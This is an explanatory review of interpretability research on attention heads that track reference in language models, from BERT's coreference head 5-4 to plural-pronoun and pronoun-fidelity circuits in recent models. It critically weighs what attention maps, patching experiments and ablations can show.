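Sabri and colleagues also intervened on the head. In 215 photographs, they took a patch on person A and gave its query the spatial request of a patch on person B. The share of attention on B minus the share on A rose from $-0.50$ to $+0.22$. Changes of the same size that left the request intact had almost no effect ($-0.49$). The swap also reversed the chosen head's preference in six of the seven other networks, including MAE and the original DINO. But in two later DINOv2 heads, attention shifted only slightly and remained higher on person A. The edit controls where one head attends, but the later heads apparently still get the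 patch's original identity from elsewhere.

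## BERT's coreference head

Sabri and colleagues read a same-object relation from attention weights without training a probe. Clark and colleagues had done much the same for text in 2019, when they identified the coreference head in BERT.

BERT is a language model trained to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides and to judge whether one passage follows another. Its training data doesn't label which expressions corefer. The version Clark and colleagues studied has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. They named each head by its layer and its number, so the coreference head, 5-4, is head 4 in layer 5.

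### From attention weights to a score

Clark and colleagues treated each head as a classifier that needs no training. The head's prediction for a given word is the other word that word attends to most, excluding special tokens.

"What Does BERT Look At?" tested BERT's attention heads on CoNLL-2012, a collection of documents in which annotators marked coreferring expressions, with each document cut to 128 tokens. For every mention with an antecedent, the test used the mention's main word, or head word ("CEO" in "the CEO"). An attention head's prediction was the word that received the most attention from this head word. The prediction counted as correct if it was the head word of any of the mention's antecedents.

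Deshpande and Narasimhan (2020), in *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers*, use the example "The CEO led her company to success". Suppose that one head's attention from "her" looks like this:

| Separator | CEO | company | led | her | success | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The scoring excludes the separator token and "her" itself. "CEO" has the largest remaining weight, so the head's prediction counts as correct. It would count the same if that weight were 0.9, but it would be wrong if "company" had received 0.25. Clark and colleagues say that excluding the special tokens makes little difference for most heads.

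The results, as percentages of mentions, were:

| Method | All | Pronouns | Proper names | Other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mention | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Nearest mention with the same head word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Rules | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| Head 5-4 | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |

The rules select the nearest identical phrase. If there is none, they select the nearest mention with the same head word, then the nearest that agrees in number, gender and person, and finally the nearest mention of any kind. A 2015 coreference system trained for the task reached 83%, but on full-length documents, so the figure is only roughly comparable.

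### How much matching words could explain

Head 5-4 outperforms word matching by only 6 points on proper names, so most of its success with names could come from linking repeated names, such as one "Mary" to another. Its advantage is larger for pronouns (17 points) and other nouns (18 points).

Word matching gets 47% of pronouns right because an earlier "she" counts as an antecedent of a later "she". A head could therefore do fairly well on pronouns while seldom linking one to a name, and the published scores don't separate links to names from links to other pronouns.

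For other nouns, Clark and colleagues suggest that the head may be able to do fuzzy matching between synonyms. That would explain how it beats a method that requires identical words, but the head would still be matching words, by meaning instead of spelling. A head that links "the firm" to "the company" because the words are similar would make mistakes in a text about two companies.

The rules are a tougher comparison, beating the head in every column even though they use only the mentions themselves. So a head could score 65% without using the rest of the sentence to work out who "she" is. Head 5-4 may well use that context, but this test can't show whether it does.

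Deshpande and Narasimhan later ran the same kind of test on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and included a network with random weights. The random network's best head scored 50% overall, with 47% for pronouns, 60% for proper names and 41% for other nouns. These scores are close to those for word matching, which is probably what the head was doing, since repeated words enter the network with the same word vector. The trained network's best head scored 68%, so training seems to account for about 18 points.

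The result also concerns one of BERT's 144 attention heads. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) describes another 2019 study in which BERT's attention weights were spread almost evenly and only weakly indicated what reflexive pronouns such as "herself" refer to.

### One antecedent or the whole set

In "Mary thanked Ann. Then Mary went home, because she was tired", the test scores a head only on the second "Mary" and on "she". Either "Mary" counts as a correct answer for "she", so a head can get a perfect score without linking "she" to both.

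If every scored mention points to a correct antecedent, following the links recovers the whole set. But a set of five mentions needs four correct links, and at 65% accuracy the chance of getting all four is $0.65^4$, or about 18%, if the errors are independent.

The test also excludes mentions that have no antecedent. The head must still attend to something at these mentions, so the first mention of "Ann" might attend most to "Mary". Treating that as a coreference link would merge the two women into one, yet the head could still get a perfect score.

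A head that grouped mentions perfectly could even do worse on this test than one that points. BERT can attend to later words as well as earlier ones, but a later mention is not an antecedent, so by Clark and colleagues' definition it counts as a miss. Imagine a head that spreads each mention's attention evenly over all the mentions in its set, with ties broken at random. For mention $k$ in a set of $n$, only $k-1$ of the $n-1$ other mentions come earlier, so the head's expected accuracy is

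$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=2}^{n}\frac{k-1}{n-1} = \frac{n}{2(n-1)} .$$

If a head attended from each mention after the first to a random other mention of the same entity, it would score on average 100% for a set of two mentions, 75% for a set of three and 62.5% for a set of five. Only the last figure is below the 65% that head 5-4 scored. The score measures how often a head points to an antecedent, so a low score would not have ruled out that the head groups mentions of the same entity.

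### Heads that link different things

Some BERT heads attend between mentions that don't corefer but are related by what linguists call bridging, where one mention depends on an earlier one for its interpretation. In a story about a house, for example, "the basement" means the basement of that house. Bridging is not a grouping relation, because chaining it would merge a house with its basement and everything in the basement.

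Pandit and Hou (2021), in *Probing for Bridging Inference in Transformer Language Models*, measured how strongly each BERT head attends from a bridging expression to its antecedent, and from the antecedent back to the expression. In both directions, attention was strongest in the higher layers. Six heads (5-1, 9-12, 11-3, and 12-2 to 12-4) attended to these pairs fairly consistently. The coreference head, 5-4, is not among them, which suggests that BERT handles coreference and bridging at least partly in different heads. But Pandit and Hou picked out the six heads from plots and did not test them on coreference.

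Pandit and Hou then added up the attention of the six heads and chose the candidate antecedent with the highest total. This was right for 20.15% of 531 expressions, compared with about 5% for guessing among an average of 22 candidates. When they had the whole of BERT fill in the blank in phrases like "the basement of ___", it was right 31.64% of the time. They suggest that many other heads each contribute a little. The word "of" probably helps too, since removing it in a harder version of the test cut accuracy from 26.36% to 12.21%.

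The six heads attended most to pairs with closely related meanings, such as "house" and "basement" or "disease" and "infection". They did poorly on pairs that require knowledge or context, such as "consultant" and the company Delmed. Similarity of meaning may therefore explain much of these heads' behavior, as it may explain head 5-4's behavior on synonyms.

### The [CLS] and separator tokens

BERT's [CLS] token has the same name as DINO's, and in both models the training uses its final vector. In BERT, that vector serves to judge whether the second passage follows the first. Clark and colleagues measured how widely the token spreads its attention by the entropy

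$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j ,$$

where $p_j$ is the weight on token $j$. An even spread over $n$ tokens has an entropy of $\ln n$. In the last layer, the average for [CLS] was 3.89 nats, the same as an even spread over 49 tokens, in passages of at most 128. Clark and colleagues find this natural, because judging two passages requires information from all over both.

In DINO, by contrast, the best heads' [CLS] maps follow the foreground. Entropy alone would not show this difference, because it measures how many tokens a head attends to, regardless of whether they belong together. A dog that fills a quarter of an image covers 49 of its 196 patches, so a DINO head that attended evenly to the whole dog would also have an entropy of 3.89 nats.

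Attention heads seem to attend to the separator token when their usual function doesn't apply. In head 8-10, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. Clark and colleagues considered whether separators might instead collect information about the whole passage for other heads to use. They doubt it, because more than 90% of the separators' attention goes to themselves and each other.

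This left open how a head can put half of its attention on a token and get almost nothing from it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found the answer in the vectors that the weights multiply. A token's contribution to a head's output has the length

$$\lVert A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j \rVert ,$$

so a large weight on a short vector adds little. A separator with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.3, while a word with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 3 contributes 0.6. In BERT, the weight on a separator and the length of its vector had a rank correlation of $-0.69$, compared with $-0.06$ for ordinary words. The more attention a separator receives, the shorter its vector tends to be, so the two largely cancel out.

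Like BERT's separator tokens, the outlier patches and registers in vision transformers attract a lot of attention. Separators seem to pass on very little information, but Darcet and colleagues found that outlier patches and registers hold information about the whole image. Newer language models also have default targets for attention. In Gemma-3-4B, most heads attend mainly to the start token or to the current token itself, according to *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026).

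A coreference head could avoid the problem with "Ann" by attending to the separator when a word has no antecedent. The separator would then represent "none", and following the head's links would not merge the two women. Clark and colleagues' score can't test this, because it leaves out both the separator and the mentions without antecedents.

### Does the pattern show what the head does?

Critics of attention analysis had argued that attention weights often fail to explain a model's predictions, because large changes to the weights frequently leave the output unchanged. Clark and colleagues reply that they want to know what BERT has learned, and that a head that tracks a linguistic relation is worth knowing about even if the model doesn't always use it. This is a fair defence of their finding, but it gives up any claim about the head's function in the model, and comparing it with object heads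 requires knowing that function.

In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) directly tested the link between heads' attention patterns and their function, though for verbs and their subjects rather than coreference. GPT-2, an early language model that predicts the next word, has four heads that usually attend from a verb to its subject. They gave the model sentences such as "The woman by the window is", where the next word could be "amused", which suits the woman, or "dusty", which suits the window. They forced all four heads to attend only to "window" from the verb.

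The score ranges from 0, where GPT-2 behaves as if the window were the only noun, to 1, where it behaves as if the woman were. If the four heads determined the subject, the score should have fallen below 0.5, but it fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. By this measure, the four heads did not clearly have more influence than four heads chosen at random. By a second measure, which used the probabilities of all possible next words, they had slightly more influence than the random heads.

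The study covers one small model and 48 sentences, and GPT-2 may well get the subject from other heads when these four fail. But the four heads followed a clear, consistent pattern, and redirecting their attention changed surprisingly little.

The evidence from translation models is more mixed. To translate "it" into German, a model needs the gender of the noun that "it" refers to. Mąka, Semerci and colleagues found one head that attends to this noun, and cutting that attention to 1% lowered accuracy by more than 10 points (*Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, 2024). Other heads attended strongly to related words without affecting accuracy. Maka, Semerci and colleagues found more of these heads in a larger model and suspect that other heads do the same work (*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in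 Context-Aware Machine Translation*, 2026).

### Training without a coreference head

Deshpande and Narasimhan approached the question from the other side, by training models whose heads had little chance to specialise in coreference. They added a term to the loss that pushed chosen heads towards fixed patterns: attending to the next token, the previous token or the first token. The weight of this term shrank to zero over the course of training. They compared three 12-layer RoBERTa models, where a lower loss means better prediction of hidden words:

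| Heads guided | Loss | Best head, CoNLL-2012 | Best head, artificial sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.47 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Half | 2.29 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| All | 2.31 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

Both guided models predicted hidden words better than the ordinary model, although their best coreference heads did worse on CoNLL-2012 than a head in an untrained network. A model can therefore reach a low loss without a good coreference head.

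The claim that a model can do without any such head rests mainly on the fully guided model, because the half-guided model still had a head that found the right antecedent in 84% of the artificial sentences. Deshpande and Narasimhan attribute the low scores to guided heads attending to their fixed patterns instead of to antecedents. That doesn't explain the half-guided model's score of 0.28, since half of its heads were unguided.

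It is also unclear whether the guided models can resolve pronouns. The loss averages over all hidden words, most of which don't depend on coreference. Guidance also allowed faster training settings, which could have lowered the loss for reasons unrelated to coreference.

If the guided models resolve pronouns, the score could easily fail to show how. A head that puts 90% of its attention on the first token might still get most of its output from an antecedent that receives the remaining 10%, if the first token's vector is short. Several heads could also resolve pronouns together. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) reports coreference accuracy of 25% to 30% across heads in an ordinary model, while one head reached 48.3% in a version designed to keep heads separate. Whether a model has a "coreference head" at all may depend on this kind of design detail.

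### A stress test for claims about heads

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked how much evidence it takes to say that a head has a particular role. The study used three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of short task: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. It distinguished four tests:

1. Does removing the head damage one kind of task more than the others?
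2. Can a probe read the task from the head's output?
3. Does putting the head's original output back repair the damage?
4. Does moving the output into a different prompt change what the model computes?

The tests can give conflicting results, as they do for clock times in the Qwen model. Removing five selected heads made the right answer about 6.5 times less likely, compared with at most 1.6 times for other tasks. Restoring the leading head's original output while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. These results alone would suggest that the head determines which calculation the model does.

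Quirke then copied the head's output from a prompt that asked for addition into one that asked for subtraction. The answer to the first prompt became about 3.4 times as likely. But copying from another *subtraction* prompt had a slightly larger effect, a factor of about 3.8. The head's output evidently carried something about the prompt in general. Without this control, the first result would have looked like a successful transfer of "addition".

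Eight heads or sets of heads passed the first three tests, and none passed the fourth. But the full fourth test covered only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, and it may not be sensitive enough. As a check, Quirke inserted a vector known to encode a task. The vector raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for a different task. Quirke therefore does not conclude that the models lack a transferable signal.

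None of the tasks involved coreference, so the results don't directly apply to head 5-4. But Clark and colleagues only observed where head 5-4 attends, which is a weaker kind of evidence than any of the four tests provides. Experiments that intervene on heads for pronouns have mostly used newer models. For example, *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) identifies heads by how much patching them changes the predicted pronoun.

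## Heads that choose pronouns in recent language models

The evidence for BERT's coreference head is where it attends. In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio instead looked for heads that change which pronoun a model predicts. They used sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", which could continue with "them", for both women, or "her", for one of them. The choice depends on whether the model treats Mary and her sister as a unit, so this task is more like grouping than finding the antecedent of "she" is.

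### A sister or a bike

Dang and colleagues generated 300 sentence openings that favour "them" and 300 that favour a singular pronoun. In the second set, "Mary and her sister" becomes "Mary and her bike". The openings involve waving or nodding at someone, so "them" would be odd if it included a bike. All the openings have the same number of tokens, so each position in a plural opening matches one in its singular counterpart. For the interventions, they kept only the plural openings for which the model predicted a plural pronoun, since "her" is also a sensible continuation.

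They also checked what makes "them" more likely. Their regression on about 350 prompts gives the following averages for the probability of the plural pronoun minus that of the singular one:

| John saw Mary … | "and" | "with" |
|---|---|---|
| … David | 0.33 | −0.34 |
| … her brother | 0.13 | −0.46 |
| … her bike | −0.53 | −0.63 |

People show the same two preferences in reading experiments. They are more likely to use a plural pronoun for two things of the same kind, and for two things joined by "and". The preferred pronoun changes between "Mary and David" and "Mary with David", even though both phrases describe nearly the same scene. Dang and colleagues could therefore weaken the preference for a plural pronoun either by replacing "sister" with "bike" or by replacing "and" with "with".

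### How path patching works

Activation patching measures a head's total effect, including its effect through later heads. If a head raises the score for "them" by 1 point directly and by another 2 points through a later head, activation patching measures an effect of 3 points and can't separate the two parts.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to separate them. To test whether head A affects head B directly, a researcher would go through these steps:

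1. Run the model on the "sister" sentence and on the "bike" sentence, and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the "sister" sentence again, but give head A its output from the "bike" sentence and hold all other heads at their stored "sister" outputs.
3. Record the query, key or value that head B would compute in this run.
4. Run the "sister" sentence once more, replace only that query, key or value of head B with the recorded one, and let everything after it respond normally.
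5. Compare the probability of "them" with its original value.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route from A to B that passes through another head. The outputs of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, can still change, so a "direct" effect is one that doesn't pass through other attention heads. The receiver can also be the model's final output instead of a head.

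Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, stress that the method finds which parts of a model matter for a behaviour on a particular dataset, not what those parts compute. They tested path patching on induction heads, which continue a repeated phrase by finding its earlier occurrence and copying the next word. In a small two-layer model, their first version of the usual explanation accounted for only 28% of these heads' effect, and adding more paths raised this to 49%.

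### The heads that attend to both people

Dang and colleagues patched two sizes of Qwen3 (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) and the older GPT2-medium. Their main results are for Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, numbered from 0. They first patched the attention output of whole layers, and only layer 23 affected the pronoun directly. Heads 12 and 13 in that layer, which they call pronoun selection heads, had the strongest effect.

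At the last word, "at", these heads attend mostly to "Mary" and "sister", with more weight on "sister". In the "bike" sentences, head 12 attends to "Mary". The difference in attention between the two nouns correlates with the difference in probability between "them" and "her" ($r = 0.78$ for head 12 and $0.77$ for head 13).

The correlation pools both kinds of sentence, though, which makes it less impressive. Suppose weights and probabilities were unrelated among the "sister" sentences and unrelated among the "bike" sentences, but the averages of the two sets lay $d$ standard deviations apart on both measures. With sets of equal size, the pooled correlation would be

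$$r = \frac{d^2/4}{1 + d^2/4},$$

which is 0.78 for $d \approx 3.8$. Two well-separated clouds of points could produce the whole result. Separate correlations for each set would be more informative.

Dang and colleagues then patched the queries, keys and values of these heads separately. Replacing the query at "at" made no difference, but replacing the key and value at "sister" greatly reduced the probability of "them". So the relevant information is already at "sister" when the selection heads read from it.

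The best-known circuit of this kind works differently. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The heads that output the name, which they call name movers, attend to "Mary" because earlier heads change the name movers' *queries* so that they avoid "John". In the plural circuit, the query seems to be the same for both kinds of sentence, and the difference comes from the nouns.

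There is a simpler explanation for the effect of the keys and values. Patching "bike" into the position of "sister" replaces a person with a thing, so "them" would become less likely even if the heads only detected whether there were two people to wave at, without any representation of a pair. Sentences containing "with" would make a better comparison, because the noun stays the same and only its context changes. Dang and colleagues used such sentences, but took the replacement value for their main test of this path from the "bike" sentences.

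The two heads are also less independent than they look. Qwen3-1.7B has 16 heads per layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so two heads share each set. In the usual arrangement, heads 12 and 13 would share a set, so they would read the same information at "sister" and differ only in their queries.

### Where the plural might come from

Dang and colleagues patched the paths from earlier heads into the selection heads' value vector at "sister" to find out what puts this information there. Heads in layers 15, 17, 19 and 21 had direct effects. The strongest was head 9 of layer 17 (L17H9), which they call a plurality formation head.

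From the last word, L17H9 attends to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister", with slightly more weight on "and" and "sister". In the "bike" sentence, it attends to the phrase only as far as "her". With "Mary with her sister", it attends to "Mary" and "with" and puts almost no weight on "sister". Its attention includes the second noun only when the phrase is a good candidate for "them". Dang and colleagues hypothesise that the head builds a representation of the plural entity and passes it to the selection heads.

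However, the patched path leads into the value vector at "sister", while the attention map shows attention from "at". A head writes only to the token that attends, and "sister" cannot attend to later words, so what L17H9 writes at "at" never reaches the value vector at "sister". It could still affect the selection heads' queries at "at", but patching those queries had no effect. A map of attention from "sister" might show whether L17H9 moves information there from "Mary" and "and". Without that map, the patching shows that L17H9 matters but not that it forms a plural.

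### A head that links pronouns to names

Head 6 of layer 13 (L13H6) is the closest counterpart to BERT's head 5-4. In the example, "her" attends to "Mary" and "he" attends to "John". When Dang and colleagues added "them" to the end of the sentence, "them" attended to the whole phrase, most strongly to "sister" and "and". They call L13H6 a pronoun interpretation head and suggest that it serves as a map of who is who.

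Patching the head changed the probability difference by about 25%, which is causal evidence of a kind that Clark and colleagues did not have for head 5-4. But the 25% measures an effect on the choice of a later pronoun, and it doesn't show that the head's links from "her" to "Mary" caused that effect.

The attention patterns also appeared with a second sentence template ("Yesterday, John saw Mary and her sister and waved at") and largely in the other models. For GPT2-medium, Dang and colleagues show selection and formation heads but no interpretation head. Its linking of pronouns to names may be less concentrated, or may happen in a head that matters less for this task.

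### The five questions

These heads differ most clearly in which token supplies the query. In the interpretation head, the pronoun supplies it, as in BERT. In the selection heads, the word before the pronoun does, because a model that predicts the next word has to determine the referent before the pronoun appears. For the formation head, the attention map and the patching results imply different query tokens.

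None of the sentences can test whether the links are transitive, because they mention each person at most twice before the blank. John appears as "John" and "he", and Mary as "Mary" and "her". A test would need at least one more mention of Mary to see whether the head links it to "Mary", to "her" or to both.

The sentences are also a weak test of whether a head tracks individuals. In the example, gender alone is enough to match "her" to Mary and "he" to John. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) describes a GPT-2 head that, after "The doctor asked the nurse a question", attends strongly from "She" to "nurse", but from "He" more to "doctor". Nothing in the sentence supports either link, so the head seems to match pronouns to the supposed gender of an occupation.

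It is less certain what the selection heads write than what they read. Wang and colleagues tested this for their name movers by applying each head's output matrices to the vector of a name. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found heads that attend to the same name but make it *less* likely, so attention to a name doesn't show that a head promotes it. Dang and colleagues report no such test. Copying couldn't explain their result, because "them" doesn't occur in the sentence. Something has to turn "Mary" and "sister" into a plural pronoun. A late feed-forward layer also strongly affects the prediction, but Dang and colleagues say they know little about what it does.

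Replacing a single head's output may understate its role. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. So a head in Qwen3 could normally play a large role even if replacing its output had a small effect, and the 25% for L13H6 does not measure how much that head contributes.

### Is "them" a group?

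The pronoun "them" groups Mary and her sister only in the everyday sense. Patches are grouped when they belong to the same object, such as a dog, but "Mary" and "her sister" refer to different people, each a member of the pair that "them" refers to. If membership counted as a link between mentions, a chain through "them" would merge the sisters into one person.

Plural entities can also overlap. In "Mary and Ann sang. Then Ann and John danced", Ann is in one plural with Mary and another with John, but Mary and John aren't in a plural together. The relation "together in a plural" is symmetric but not transitive, so it doesn't divide people into separate groups the way objects divide the patches of an image.

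Language has a closer equivalent of parts forming an object. In "Hook up the engine and the boxcar, and send it to Avon", an example from earlier research on people, "it" refers to the assembled train. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (2025), an earlier study by the same three researchers, tested language models on sentences of this kind. The models favoured the whole more when the context joined the parts. But Aya-Expanse-8B also chose the whole in 21.3% of prompts where no whole was available, perhaps because the word for it was more common. The study examined only the models' answers, so it is unknown whether the plural heads are involved in these cases.

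DINO's [CLS] maps often pick out two dogs on a lawn together, which is the image counterpart of "them". The selection heads resemble these maps more than they resemble BERT's coreference head. In both the selection heads and DINO, one token gathers information from the parts of the input that matter for the output, and that token's final vector determines the output. Its single map can pick out the two sisters or the two dogs, but can't separate one from the other. In a coreference head, every mention has its own query, and the map links mentions to each other.

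The resemblance is only partial. The pronoun depends on whether there is one antecedent or two, so the model has to preserve that number somewhere between the selection heads' output and the prediction. DINO's training doesn't require its [CLS] token to preserve number, so the token can merge two dogs without error. A decoder also predicts the next word at every position, so "at" is one of many readouts of the preceding text, whereas [CLS] is a dedicated summary token.

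### Three ways to fill a blank

Even if a head reliably attends to the right person, the model might choose the pronoun for another reason. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, designed a task in which the possible reasons lead to different answers. Each text introduces someone with a pronoun, may then mention another person with a different pronoun, and ends with a sentence about the person introduced first, with the pronoun left blank. For example, a text might call a technician "they" and a customer "she", and then end with "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair."

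Two people who filled in 600 such blanks each got 99.8% right. The language models' accuracy fell by 34 percentage points on average once the text mentioned a second person.

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked inside ten later models for three mechanisms that could fill the blank:

- *Binding* retrieves the pronoun that the text gave the technician ("they").
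- *Recency* repeats the latest pronoun ("she").
- *Stereotype* uses the pronoun that the model associates with technicians ("he").

These models show the same weakness to very different degrees. With a second person in the text, accuracy fell from 90% to 49% for Llama-3.1-70B, but only from 93% to 82% for Qwen2.5-72B. All ten models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well do better. In *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, Gautam (2026) found that training on worked solutions, mostly in maths, code and logic, raised accuracy on pronoun tasks by a relative 31%. Most of those models were still only just above chance where chance could be calculated.

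### Swapping part of a vector

Patching a whole vector would transfer all three kinds of information at once. Trinley and colleagues therefore used a method that searches for the part of a vector that carries one of them. Write $h_b$ for the vector of a token in the sentence they change (the base) and $h_s$ for the corresponding vector in the sentence they copy from (the source). The method learns perpendicular directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$ of length one and computes

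$$h^* = h_b + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \big(u_j \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\, u_j .$$

The result matches the source along the learned directions and the base along all directions orthogonal to them. For example, if $h_b = (1, 3)$, $h_s = (5, 1)$ and the only learned direction is $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, which measures the sum of the two entries, then the new vector is $(2, 4)$. Its entries sum to 6, as in the source, and the second exceeds the first by 2, as in the base.

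To look for binding, Trinley and colleagues could take a base in which the technician is "they" and a source in which the technician is "she". Training adjusts the directions and their number until the swap makes the model answer "she". The score is the share of test cases in which the answer changes as the mechanism predicts. With three pronouns, guessing would score about a third.

In the six models they searched this way, the best layer scored from 0.62 to 1.00 for binding, 0.64 to 1.00 for recency, and 0.60 to 0.90 for stereotype. All three kinds of information are therefore present in a form that can change the answer. But the method searches for directions that change the answer, so it could also find one that the model seldom uses on ordinary text.

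Trinley and colleagues then applied the directions learned for each mechanism to three sets of sentences in which different pairs of mechanisms agree. The binding and stereotype directions tended to succeed and fail on the same sets, while recency followed a different pattern. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, binding scored 0.94 and stereotype 0.81 on one set, while recency scored 0.53. On another set, binding scored 0.32 and stereotype 0.39, while recency scored 0.90.

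Trinley and colleagues defined a model's stereotype for an occupation as the pronoun to which it assigns the highest probability without any context. The smallest OLMo model favored "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurse and receptionist, while OLMo-2-7B favored "she" for nearly all of them, including surgeon and engineer. In these two models, the stereotype mechanism is hard to distinguish from a general preference for one pronoun.

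### How much the mixture explains

To see how the mechanisms combine, Trinley and colleagues gave each possible answer $a$ a score:

$$\text{score}(a) = w_G\,[a = g] + w_R(r)\,[a = r] + w_S(s)\,[a = s].$$

Here $g$, $r$ and $s$ are the pronouns that binding, recency and stereotype predict, and each bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the technician example, weights of 1 for binding, 2 for recency and 1.5 for stereotype give "they" 19%, "she" 51% and "he" 31%.

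The mixture matched the models' pronoun probabilities with a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995, which Trinley and colleagues describe as explaining 91% to 99.5% of behaviour. The measure is Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap, so these percentages are not the share of pronouns the mixture predicts correctly. The similarity can be high even when the mixture's most likely pronoun differs from the model's. For example, if the mixture predicted 55% "he", 35% "she" and 10% "they", and the model's actual probabilities were 35%, 55% and 10%, the similarity would be about 0.97. Binding alone scored at least 0.86 in nine of the ten models.

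Trinley and colleagues conclude that recency and stereotype account for most of the signal and binding contributes little. Leaving binding out lowered the similarity by at most 0.024, and in OLMo-2-13B raised it from 0.953 to 0.975. But the comparison favors recency and stereotype, because they have three weights each, one per pronoun, and can also capture a model's general preference for "he", while binding has only one weight. And a mixture that includes binding can set binding's weight to zero, so the worse fit with binding in OLMo-2-13B suggests overfitting or incomplete training more than noise in the model.

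The accuracy scores are stronger evidence against the conclusion. When the text mentions a second person, the latest pronoun is wrong by design and the default pronoun for the occupation is right only about a third of the time, so a model that followed either one would fill at most about a third of the blanks correctly. Qwen2.5-72B got 82% right and Gemma-2-9B 80%, although leaving binding out of their mixtures lowered the similarity by only 0.002 and 0.001. These models must somehow be getting the technician's pronoun from the text. The mixture may not capture this because Trinley and colleagues fitted it to runs in which they had replaced vectors, not to ordinary runs.

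### Two copying routes

Trinley and colleagues also looked for the heads involved, building on a distinction from *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025). Some heads copy text token by token. Others, the concept-copying heads, attend to the last token of a longer word and copy the word as a unit of meaning. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 of the token-copying heads from Llama-2-7B, the model paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Removing the concept-copying heads made the model worse at translation but no worse at copying nonsense.

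Trinley and colleagues expected binding and stereotype to use the concept route, since both retrieve a pronoun through the occupation, and recency to use the token route. They ranked heads by how much patching their output at the blank changed the probability of a pronoun, then removed the top heads in order, setting their outputs to zero. Accuracy on 50 new examples changed as follows:

| Model | Concept heads removed | Accuracy | Token heads removed | Accuracy |
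|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 → 0.16 | 72 | 0.80 → 0.44 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 → 0.70 | 61 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 49 | 0.80 → 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 → 0.30 | 1 | 0.46 → 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 21 | 0.48 → 0.76 |

In OLMo-2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, a few heads account for most of the concept route. Removing the same number of random heads caused a drop of only 0.07 in each model. This did not hold in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing random heads did as much damage as removing the selected ones.

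The results for the token route are harder to interpret. Trinley and colleagues describe it as spread over many heads, yet removing a single head from Qwen2.5-7B nearly doubled its accuracy. They take the gains in Qwen and Llama as a sign that the two routes compete, so that weakening one helps the other. That is plausible, but the method they describe for finding the token heads seems flawed. In their example, the latest pronoun is "he" in the run that supplies the head's output and "she" in the run that receives it, and the score is the gain for "she". A head that copies the latest pronoun would bring in "he" and score low, so the list of token heads may contain heads that do something else. The results are also uncertain because heads were removed by setting their outputs to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results and used average outputs instead.

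### Attending to the right noun

The concept route makes attention maps ambiguous. A head that attends from the blank to "technician" could retrieve "they" because the text used that pronoun, or "he" because the model associates technicians with men. The map would be the same in both cases, and if the text had used "he" for the technician, the answer would be too.

A head can also find the right noun without representing who did what. Wang and colleagues' circuit selects "Mary" by avoiding the name that occurs twice. When they inserted "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When they repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The heads that attend to Mary in the original sentence depend heavily on how often each name occurs, although they appear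 to track who receives the drink.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes how GPT-2 small continues "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". Two heads in the middle layers attend to the name, but the late heads that output the pronoun attend to "is", where information about Dave has apparently moved by then. A search for heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the name would miss these late heads.

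Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* that a correct translation doesn't prove that a model used the pronoun. They had models translate English sentences containing a pronoun that reveals a person's gender into Italian, where most names of professions have a gender. Llama 2 chose the right form in 48.9% of sentences. When they instead scored pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" or "she", and required both translations to be right, the score fell to 13.1%. A system that ignored the pronoun and gave every profession a fixed gender would get half of a balanced set right and none of the pairs, so Llama 2 was not far from ignoring it. A version trained further on translation and on following instructions reached 36.7%.

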